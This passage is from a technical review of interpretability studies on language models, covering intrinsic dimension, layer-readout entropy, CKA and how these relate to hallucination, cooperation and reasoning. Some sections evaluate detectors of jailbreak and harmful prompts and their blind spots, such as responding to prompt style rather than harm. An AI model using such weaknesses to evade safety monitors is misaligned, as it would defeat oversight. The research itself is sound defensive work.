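To illustrate the middle step, they consider a case where the probability is divided at random among D tokens. The average entropy is then 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D, or 1.93 nats for 10 tokens and 2.60 for 20. Real predictions follow this pattern only loosely. In Llama 3 8B, the logarithm of the scores' ID had a correlation of 0.6 with average entropy, which leaves almost two thirds of the variance unexplained. ID alone cannot determine entropy, because doubling all the scores would leave their ID unchanged but lower the entropy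 of every prediction.

Shuffling a prompt raises its within-prompt intrinsic dimension (ID) and also makes the text harder to predict, which gives some support to a link between the two. When one prompt was shuffled in smaller blocks, its ID peak rose higher. Word frequency cannot explain this, since the words stay the same.

Word frequency and topic could still explain part of the correlation between ID and surprisal across unshuffled prompts. These prompts came from a collection with 22 sources, and repetition in a code file, for example, may lower both its ID and its surprisal. Computing the correlation separately for each source, among prompts with similar numbers of distinct words, would show how much of it remains. Like the link between curvature and output entropy, the result shows that a geometric quantity tracks uncertainty, but it doesn't give a better way to measure uncertainty,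 since surprisal is available from the same pass through the model.

Viswanathan and colleagues also used ID to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. They computed the ID of each prompt at every layer of Llama 3 8B and trained a linear classifier on these values. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the average tuned-lens entropy at each layer. The table gives accuracy on three datasets of 500- to 1,000-token prompts, where guessing would give 50%.

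| Dataset | ID profile | Entropy profile | Better of two safety models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94% | 96% | 64% |
| Jailbreak | 92% | 65% | 53% |
| Attack | 90% | 98% | 80% |

The ID profile did slightly worse than the entropy profile on two datasets and much better on the third. It did not have that advantage on shorter prompts. On Jailbreak prompts of 100 to 500 tokens, ID reached only 59% to 68%, compared with 88% to 98% for entropy. Entropy did better on all three datasets in every length group below 500 tokens, while ID did better in both comparisons on prompts of 500 to 600 tokens.

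The large margin over the safety models, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, is less impressive because only the classifiers were trained on examples from each dataset. In the Attack dataset, the benign prompts came from a general text collection while the malicious ones were instructions to a chatbot, so a classifier could separate them by source or topic without detecting malice. The study reports that ID classifiers transferred well between datasets, particularly from Malicious and Attack, but it includes neither a classifier that uses only the words nor a probe on the hidden states.

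### Intrinsic dimension and multiple-choice accuracy

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi and colleagues examined whether ID relates to answering correctly. They decoded the running vector at each layer to see where the correct option became the model's prediction. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, accuracy rose most sharply after the ID of the feed-forward outputs peaked. They interpret this as the model compressing its representations just before its prediction settles, but describe the evidence as correlational.

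The ID estimates come from last-token states pooled over a whole dataset, so they cannot identify which questions a model is likely to get wrong. They could only indicate which models will do well. Within the LLaMA family, models with lower ID at the last layer tended to be more accurate, but the strength of this relationship varied greatly between datasets. Joshi and colleagues call last-layer ID a "very weak" proxy for how well a model generalises. The correlation disappeared among models that performed above the baseline. It may therefore have reflected the difference between models that could do a task and models that were guessing, which an accuracy test would measure directly.

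Adding solved examples to the prompt also lowered last-layer ID, and in arithmetic tasks it generally raised accuracy. However, extra examples also give every prompt more shared text and show the model what form the answer should take. Either effect could lower the ID without improving the model's reasoning.

### Detectors built on layer-readout entropy

The strongest results come from layer-readout entropy. TriLens, the detector by Yang and colleagues, applies the logit lens to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the running vector in every layer. This gives 84 entropies per answer for a 28-layer model, and a small neural network learns to recognise false answers from them.

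Yang and colleagues tested it on four question-answering benchmarks, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The following scores are averages over the 12 model-benchmark combinations.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.91 |
| ICR Probe, which tracks how each layer updates the hidden state | 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.77 |
| Output entropy, adjusted for length | 0.68 |

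TriLens had the highest score in 11 combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where the hidden-state classifier scored 0.830 and TriLens 0.810. Using only the running vector's entropies lowered the average to 0.87, so they provided most of the signal, but the attention and feed-forward outputs added some. A linear classifier on the same entropies also beat ICR Probe in every combination.

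TriLens's gains over the baselines are large, but it learned from thousands of labelled answers, while the output-entropy baseline was a single number with no training. A network trained on the output entropy and probability of every token would be a fairer baseline. The hidden-state classifier might also have been weak, because the performance of such classifiers depends heavily on the layer they use. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, the average AUROC for Llama ranged from 0.603 to 0.725 depending on the rule used to choose the layer.

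Length is a more serious concern because TriLens had no length baseline, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that false answers tend to be longer in HaluEval, one of the four benchmarks. The labels for HaluEval and SQuAD2 came with the datasets, and the researchers recorded the entropies while the models read supplied answers. A detector could then learn how a dataset's false answers differ in style from its true ones, which would not help it detect errors the model makes itself.

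Tests on new data partly answer this objection. When Yang and colleagues trained on one benchmark and tested on another, TriLens averaged 0.848, compared with 0.738 for ICR Probe and 0.678 for the hidden-state classifier. TriLens had therefore learned more than the quirks of a single dataset, though a tendency for false answers to be longer could carry over across datasets. They did not test whether a detector trained on one model works on another. It would not work directly on a model with a different number of layers, because the number of entropies would differ.

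*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) applies layer-readout entropy to harmful prompts. It uses the change in entropy from token to token within a prompt, because the average level gave inconsistent results across models. The simplest score is the fraction of steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. This score requires no classifier, but finding the direction requires labelled examples. Entropy typically moved downward on harmful prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and upward in Gemma-7B.

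At about 69% of the models' depth, this score had an average AUROC of 0.941 in both Llama and Qwen, and 0.759 in Gemma. The researchers chose that depth because the score did best there on average, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. The averages cover three collections of harmful prompts, each compared with two collections of ordinary ones.

The result reversed when the benign prompts resembled harmful ones in style. The average AUROC dropped to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436, so the detector usually scored harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether its content is harmful.

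Prompt length might produce the same pattern. If entropy usually falls over the first few tokens as context accumulates and then levels off, short prompts will have a larger share of falling steps. The published formula also omits the final normalisation, so a change in vector length along the prompt could look like a trend in entropy. The researchers leave comparisons with prompt length, topic, perplexity and hidden-state probes to future work.

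A related method, *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), looks for memorised benchmark questions. It decodes the probabilities of the ten digits at each layer and trains a network to recognise questions that a model has seen in training. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the network had an AUROC of 0.982 on the original questions and 0.944 on reworded ones. The seen and unseen questions came from different competitions and years, so the network might have learned differences in topic or difficulty. Fine-tuning the model on a fixed set of questions raised the share of them that the detector flagged from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, which reduces this worry.

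### How the gains compare

The table gives gains in AUROC unless it states otherwise. Several models in one row have their gains in the same order.

| Study and measurement | Target | Models | Baseline | Gain | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, local ID | wrong answers | Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B | semantic entropy | +0.05, +0.03 | answer length, rare final words |
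| *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, local ID | wrong answers | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | semantic entropy | 0.00, −0.10 | no gain to explain |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, effective rank | wrong answers | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | answer length | +0.01, 0.00 | answer length |
| Viswanathan and colleagues, ID within a prompt | average surprisal | four models of 6.7 to 8 billion parameters | none | not measured | topic, repeated words |
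| Viswanathan and colleagues, ID profile | malicious prompts | Llama 3 8B | entropy profile | −2, +27 and −8 points of accuracy on three datasets | source, topic |
| Joshi and colleagues, last-layer ID | multiple-choice accuracy | LLaMA family | none | not measured | weak models that guess |
| Yang and colleagues, layer-readout entropy | false answers | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B | hidden-state classifier | +0.14 on average | answer length, writing style |
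| Nikolenko and colleagues, entropy trend | harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-7B | mean entropy at the same layer, one pair of datasets | +0.30, +0.05, +0.12 | prompt length, style, topic |

None of these measurements has beaten output probability, length and a hidden-state probe on both new data and new models, though TriLens comes closest. A stricter test would use answers the models wrote themselves, compare right and wrong answers of equal length, and train every baseline on the same labels. To test transfer between models, one could sample each entropy profile at the same fractions of total depth, train the detector on two models, and apply it unchanged to a third.

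## Testing whether similar representations mean similar behaviour

A detector trained on one model would be more likely to work on another if models with similar hidden states also behaved alike, but similar hidden states don't guarantee similar behaviour. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that two simple networks can produce the same outputs from different hidden states, or different outputs from the same hidden states. Only experiments can show how often this happens in trained models.

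### Same outputs, different hidden states

Braun and colleagues studied networks with two linear layers. The first multiplies an input by a matrix W₁ to give a hidden state, and the second multiplies the hidden state by W₂ to give the output. Now take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is the same as before, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q:

W₂Q⁻¹ × QW₁ = W₂W₁

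But every hidden state h has become Qh. Unless Q is just a rotation, CKA can fall almost to zero.

Suppose, for example, that two networks have to output x + y for each of the four sentences about birds and tax law, where x records the topic and y records negation. The first network has the hidden state (10x, y) and reads it out with weights 0.1 and 1. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 gives the second network's hidden state, (x, 10y), which it reads out with weights 1 and 0.1. Both networks output x + y for every sentence, but the CKA between their hidden states is 0.02.

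Two networks can also have the same representations but behave differently. If we change the first network's second readout weight from 1 to −1, it outputs x − y. Its hidden states stay the same, so its CKA with the original network is exactly 1, but its output changes for all four sentences.

Braun and colleagues made the same point with a task in which a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solved the task but arranged the items' hidden states in the shape of an elephant. The Gram matrix of those states had a clear structure that was unrelated to the hierarchy.

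### How noise limits this freedom

Noise in the input does not rule out such solutions, because it reaches the output through the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every choice of Q. Accuracy on new inputs does not rule them out either, since two networks that compute the same function make the same errors. Noise in the weights is different because it affects W₁ and W₂ separately.

Suppose a network multiplies the topic by s in its first layer and by 1/s in its second. An error of size e in the first weight changes the output by e/s, and an error of the same size in the second weight changes it by es. The two squared errors add up to

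e² (s² + 1/s²)

This is smallest when s is 1 and 50 times as large when s is 10. So a network that has to tolerate errors in its weights cannot stretch its hidden states freely.

Braun and colleagues showed that networks robust to weight noise must use what they call task-specific representations, in which the training data alone determine the Gram matrix. The hidden states can still be rotated, but rotation does not change CKA. Two such networks trained on the same data would therefore have a CKA of 1. In the hierarchy task, these networks had similar hidden states for items close together in the hierarchy. Simulations with nonlinear networks followed the same principles.

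Language models' hidden states are probably less arbitrary than the theorem allows. Developers usually train these models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and in the linear network the solution with the smallest weights is one of the task-specific ones. Normalisation also prevents a transformer from stretching its running vector arbitrarily without changing its outputs. But nobody has shown how closely weight decay and normalisation tie a language model's hidden states to what it computes.

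### Six tests with known answers

Testing whether a similarity measure detects differences that matter requires pairs of models whose true similarity is known. For the *ReSi* benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues trained such models on graphs, text and images, and compared representations from the last hidden layer. The benchmark covers 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets.

| Test | What a good measure should show | Source of the known answer |
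|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | less similarity between models whose accuracy differs more | predictions |
| Output difference | less similarity between models that disagree more on individual inputs | predictions |
| Random labels | models trained on true labels differ from models trained on partly or fully random ones | design |
| Shortcuts | models that rely on a planted clue to the label differ from models that cannot | design |
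| Augmentation | models trained on altered inputs differ from models trained on the originals | design |
| Layer order | similarity falls as layers get further apart | design |

The accuracy test is the coarsest. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate may make the same mistakes or disagree on 20% of inputs, and their accuracy difference is zero in both cases. The output test distinguishes these cases, but the disagreement could come from the final classifier rather than its input hidden states.

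In the tests grounded in design, researchers know how they trained the models and assume that the training changed the hidden states accordingly. The shortcut test is especially relevant to CKA because high-variance directions dominate the CKA score, so CKA could miss a planted clue that adds little variance.

For language, *ReSi* uses BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, all fine-tuned as classifiers. The BERT models come from 25 separate training runs. The ALBERT models all start from one pretrained model and the SmolLM2 models from another, so models within each group share most of their training, and a measure has to detect fairly small differences between them. None of the tests involves open-ended text, so a measure that does well on *ReSi* may still predict poorly how two chatbots will differ.

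### Similar answers in different languages

Outputs need a correction for chance just as CKA does. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, used a score that removes this expected agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options, and their errors are unrelated, they agree on about 81% of questions. If they are observed to agree on 90%, κ is only 0.46.

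Mishra and colleagues used κ to measure how consistently eight Gemma and Qwen models answered the same multiple-choice questions in 20 languages. Larger and more accurate models gave more consistent answers across languages. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, the researchers compared the last-token hidden states of translated sentences by taking their cosine similarity and subtracting the cosine similarity of sentences that did not match. Pairs of languages with more similar answers tended to have more similar hidden states.

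This correlation was found within single models and over a limited set of layers, and the amount of training text could explain it. A model trained on a lot of Spanish and English text may both answer consistently across the two languages and represent their sentences similarly. When Mishra and colleagues compared different models in the same language, agreement had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia articles in that language. Controlling for the amount of text in each language would show whether any link between answers and hidden states remains.

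### Games between pairs of models

Potter and colleagues tested a less direct kind of behaviour, how two models act together. Their 23 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, form 253 pairs of different models. Adding each model paired with itself gives 276. Every pair played four games that reward cooperation:

- In word guessing, one model picks a word for each letter of the alphabet and gives a one-word hint, and the other guesses the word.
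- In the public good game, each player starts with $100 and chooses how much to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by 30% and is split equally, over five rounds.
- In divide-a-dollar, each player demands part of a dollar. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to a dollar or less, and otherwise neither gets anything.
- In the Keynesian beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and scores more the closer it is to two thirds of the average.

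The researchers related the outcomes to CKA with a regression that allows for some models being better players than others. Their fitted lines give the following outcomes for the lowest and highest CKA scores in the study, measured on Wikipedia passages and averaged over all pairs of layers:

| Game | CKA of 0.106 | CKA of 0.92 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | 9.0 correct | 14.8 correct | 26 words in all |
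| Public good | $154 | $197 | $371 if both always contribute everything |
| Divide-a-dollar | $1.52 | $1.87 | $2.50 from five equal splits |
| Beauty contest | 421 points | 436 points | maximum of 500 |

CKA measured on mathematics problems or on questions about common misconceptions gave the same trends. Debiased CKA did too, so the inflation of ordinary CKA does not explain the trends.

The other four tasks measured novelty. Two models brainstormed separately and then saw their combined ideas. Each then wrote a story, a fictional biography, a haiku or an answer about the best thing about a vacation. Potter and colleagues counted how many of ten responses were distinct. After adjustment for differences in benchmark performance, more similar pairs wrote significantly fewer distinct haiku and vacation answers, but the decreases for stories and biographies were not significant. Response quality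 showed no clear trend.

They also compared two responses from the same model, one written after brainstorming with a partner model and one written from its own ideas alone, and measured how much information the responses shared. In all four tasks, the responses shared more information when the two models were more similar. This makes sense because a partner with similar ideas adds little to the brainstorm.

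### What else could explain cooperation

Similar models might do well in these games only because they make the same moves. In the public good game and divide-a-dollar, CKA still predicted the outcome after the researchers adjusted for the difference between the players' choices. It did not in the beauty contest, where the best strategy is for both players to choose zero and some models always do.

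The word-guessing game lacks this adjustment, although it needs one more than the other games do. A model asked for a word beginning with M tends to choose certain words over others, and a partner with the same tendencies could guess the word without the hint. Potter and colleagues argue that giving a hint and interpreting one are different skills, so success is not trivial even for a model paired with itself. Rerunning the game without hints would show how much of the success comes from shared word preferences.

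The 23 self-pairs are another concern, because they have high CKA and may coordinate well for reasons that do not apply to different models. The researchers added a term for identical players, alongside their other controls, to a regression that pooled the games, and CKA still significantly predicted cooperation. A simple gap between self-pairs and all other pairs therefore does not explain the slope.

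This is reassuring, but the 23 self-pairs still influence the slope, because a model's score with itself, averaged over all layer pairs, varies from model to model. The adjustment also covers only the pooled games, not the table's figures for each game. Rerunning each regression on only the 253 pairs of different models would show how much the self-pairs affect the results.

The size of the adjusted effect is also uncertain. The coefficient for cooperation was 0.060 in the main experiment, which used a temperature of 0.7, and 0.336 when the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.3. Temperature controls how random a model's outputs are. As described, each coefficient is the change in cooperation, in standard deviations, between the lowest and highest CKA, so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to moderate.

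### Early layers and late layers

Potter and colleagues also computed CKA separately for the first, middle and last third of each model. The first third had the steepest slope in most comparisons, and the researchers suggest that a shared grounding in word meanings underlies cooperation.

A steep slope does not imply a strong association, though. The slope gives the change in outcome for each unit of CKA. If pairs of models differ less in their early-layer CKA than in their late-layer CKA, the early slope will be steeper even when both predict the outcome equally well. Dividing each slope by its standard error, which follows from the published confidence intervals, gives a fairer comparison:

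| Game | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | 7.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Public good | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Divide-a-dollar | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Beauty contest | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

On this scale, the early layers have no consistent advantage. In word guessing, where shared word meanings should matter most, the three groups are almost equal. The results support a link between CKA and cooperation but do not show that it is specific to the early layers.

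### Problems that models solve or fail

*Convergence Without Understanding* keeps the models fixed and tests whether their representations are more alike on problems they solve. The researchers gave 14 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 200 problems each from mathematics, science, commonsense reasoning and common misconceptions. They recorded the hidden state of the last token of each prompt and computed ordinary linear CKA for all 91 pairs of models.

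| What the researchers compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| 201 hard problems, solved by at most 4 models | 0.897 |
| 224 easy problems, solved by at least 10 models | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.76 |
| Easy mathematics problems | 0.89 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Trained models, all 800 problems | 0.612 |
| Untrained models, all 800 problems | 0.864 |

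The models were more alike on the problems that most of them failed. If models converge because they represent the world correctly, they should be more alike on the problems that most of them solve. The researchers conclude that models share a way of processing input but not a way of reasoning.

The high scores alone are weak evidence of convergence. Ordinary CKA is inflated with only about 200 inputs, and the inflation can differ between hard and easy problems. If the participation ratio were 100 for hard problems and 50 for easy ones, the chance levels would be about 0.33 and 0.18. Debiased CKA would remove this difference in chance levels.

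Inflation is probably not the whole explanation, because nearest-neighbour overlap shows the same pattern. With five neighbours per problem, the models shared 64.5% of neighbours on hard problems and 58.4% on easy ones. The overlap expected by chance is below 3% for both groups.

The mixture of benchmarks is a more serious flaw. Problems from one benchmark share a format, and every model can separate science questions from unfinished stories. A group that mixes distinct formats will therefore tend to have high CKA, even if the models represent individual problems differently. Within single benchmarks, CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for commonsense reasoning, but lower by 0.122 for mathematics. These differences average 0.02, compared with 0.067 when the benchmarks are pooled.

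The paper suggests that the pattern reverses in mathematics because few methods lead to a correct answer, so models that succeed must work alike. The researchers acknowledge that they formed this explanation after seeing the result. A mathematical solution also takes many tokens to write, and the study takes its hidden states from before the first one, so they can show how a model represents the problem but not the reasoning that follows.

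### Before and after the decision

The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 looks like the clearest sign that models encode inputs alike and then diverge. The researchers placed the "decision" at the first layer where a linear probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. But the model may not have chosen an answer by that layer, because the probe could make this prediction by detecting an easy type of question.

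Some divergence in late layers is also expected for causes unrelated to reasoning, because the last layers prepare scores for the model's own vocabulary and the models in the study have different tokenisers. Another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. The two figures may come from different selections of layers, in which case the size of the drop depends heavily on that selection.

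Untrained models had higher CKA scores than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612) and also shared more nearest neighbours. The paper infers that training drives models apart from a common starting point. Part of the CKA difference may be inflation, since random weights could spread the hidden states over more directions. The neighbour result is harder to dismiss, but it probably reflects the texts. An untrained transformer still mixes the vectors of a prompt's tokens, so prompts with the same template and words will lie close together in any untrained model. Either way, since untrained models reach 0.864, a score of 0.897 between trained models cannot count as evidence of learned similarity.

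### Removing information about correctness

The researchers also trained a probe to predict correctness from one model's hidden states and applied it to another model's. It was right 66% of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the gain is about three percentage points. Because benchmarks differ in difficulty, the probe might achieve this small gain just by identifying which benchmark a problem came from.

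They then removed the directions that the probe used. This changed only 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% on the 224 easy problems. By contrast, switching off the single most influential attention head changed between 20% and 63% of answers in six models, so the answers were not simply hard to change.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that models share information about correctness but do not use it. A probe that barely beats a constant guess has found little information about correctness, so removing the directions it uses should have little effect. A model can also answer a question without representing whether it will be right. A more informative experiment would remove information about the answer itself, such as which option the model favours, and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of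 random directions.

### Local dimension in image models

*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* tested whether a single geometric property explains why some models resemble each other and also perform well. It used pretrained vision models and brain scans of people looking at photographs, but no language models.

The researchers measured alignment with linear regression instead of CKA. They reduced each model's image vectors to 300 principal components, then fitted a regression to predict one model's vectors from another's. The alignment score is the share of variance that the regression explained on new images, averaged over both directions. They estimated intrinsic dimension with the maximum-likelihood method, using 100 neighbours in their main analysis.

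*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* found that models with lower local dimension were more accurate on ImageNet. They also aligned better with the most accurate model, and their vectors better predicted activity in a visual area of the brain. Larger models and models trained on more data had lower local dimension, and the paper offers this as a geometric explanation of why scaling helps.

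All of these are correlations across models, and scale could produce them without local dimension having any effect. A larger model trained on more images may be more accurate, more like the best model and lower in local dimension, all for separate reasons. Using the most accurate model as the reference also creates some of the correlation between similarity and accuracy, because models that resemble it are likely to share its design or training data. Comparing models of equal size and training data, or training a model to have lower local dimension, would be a better test.

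The direction of the effect may not hold for language. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that language models with a higher peak in ID predict text better, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* linked higher ID to better predictions of brain responses. These studies do not contradict the vision result, because they compared layers or peaks within language models and used different estimators and scales, but they do rule out a general rule that lower dimension is better.

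### Reconciling the results

The findings on games and on reasoning problems don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different comparisons. Potter and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same texts. Pairs with high CKA may have overlapping training data or similar training methods, which could also give them similar habits in a game. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared sets of problems across the same pairs. CKA could indicate which models have a common background but be a poor guide to which problems they solve in the same way.

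The theorem of Braun and colleagues also limits what we can conclude from the games. If someone altered a model's hidden states without changing its outputs, it would play every game exactly as before, even if its CKA with its partner fell. CKA can therefore indicate that two models will cooperate, but it cannot cause them to. It may still be enough for choosing models to work together, provided it predicts cooperation better than a simpler comparison of their outputs. Potter and colleagues adjusted for differences in moves during the game, but a stronger baseline would be agreement on ordinary questions, corrected for chance as Mishra and colleagues did.

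If models encode inputs alike and diverge only in their later layers, late-layer CKA should predict differences in their behaviour better than early-layer CKA, but in most of the games it did no better. Huh and colleagues also expect models to grow more alike as they improve, whereas the untrained models in *Convergence Without Understanding* were more alike than the trained ones. Measuring debiased CKA and chance-corrected agreement on the same problems, for the same pairs of models throughout training, would address both discrepancies.
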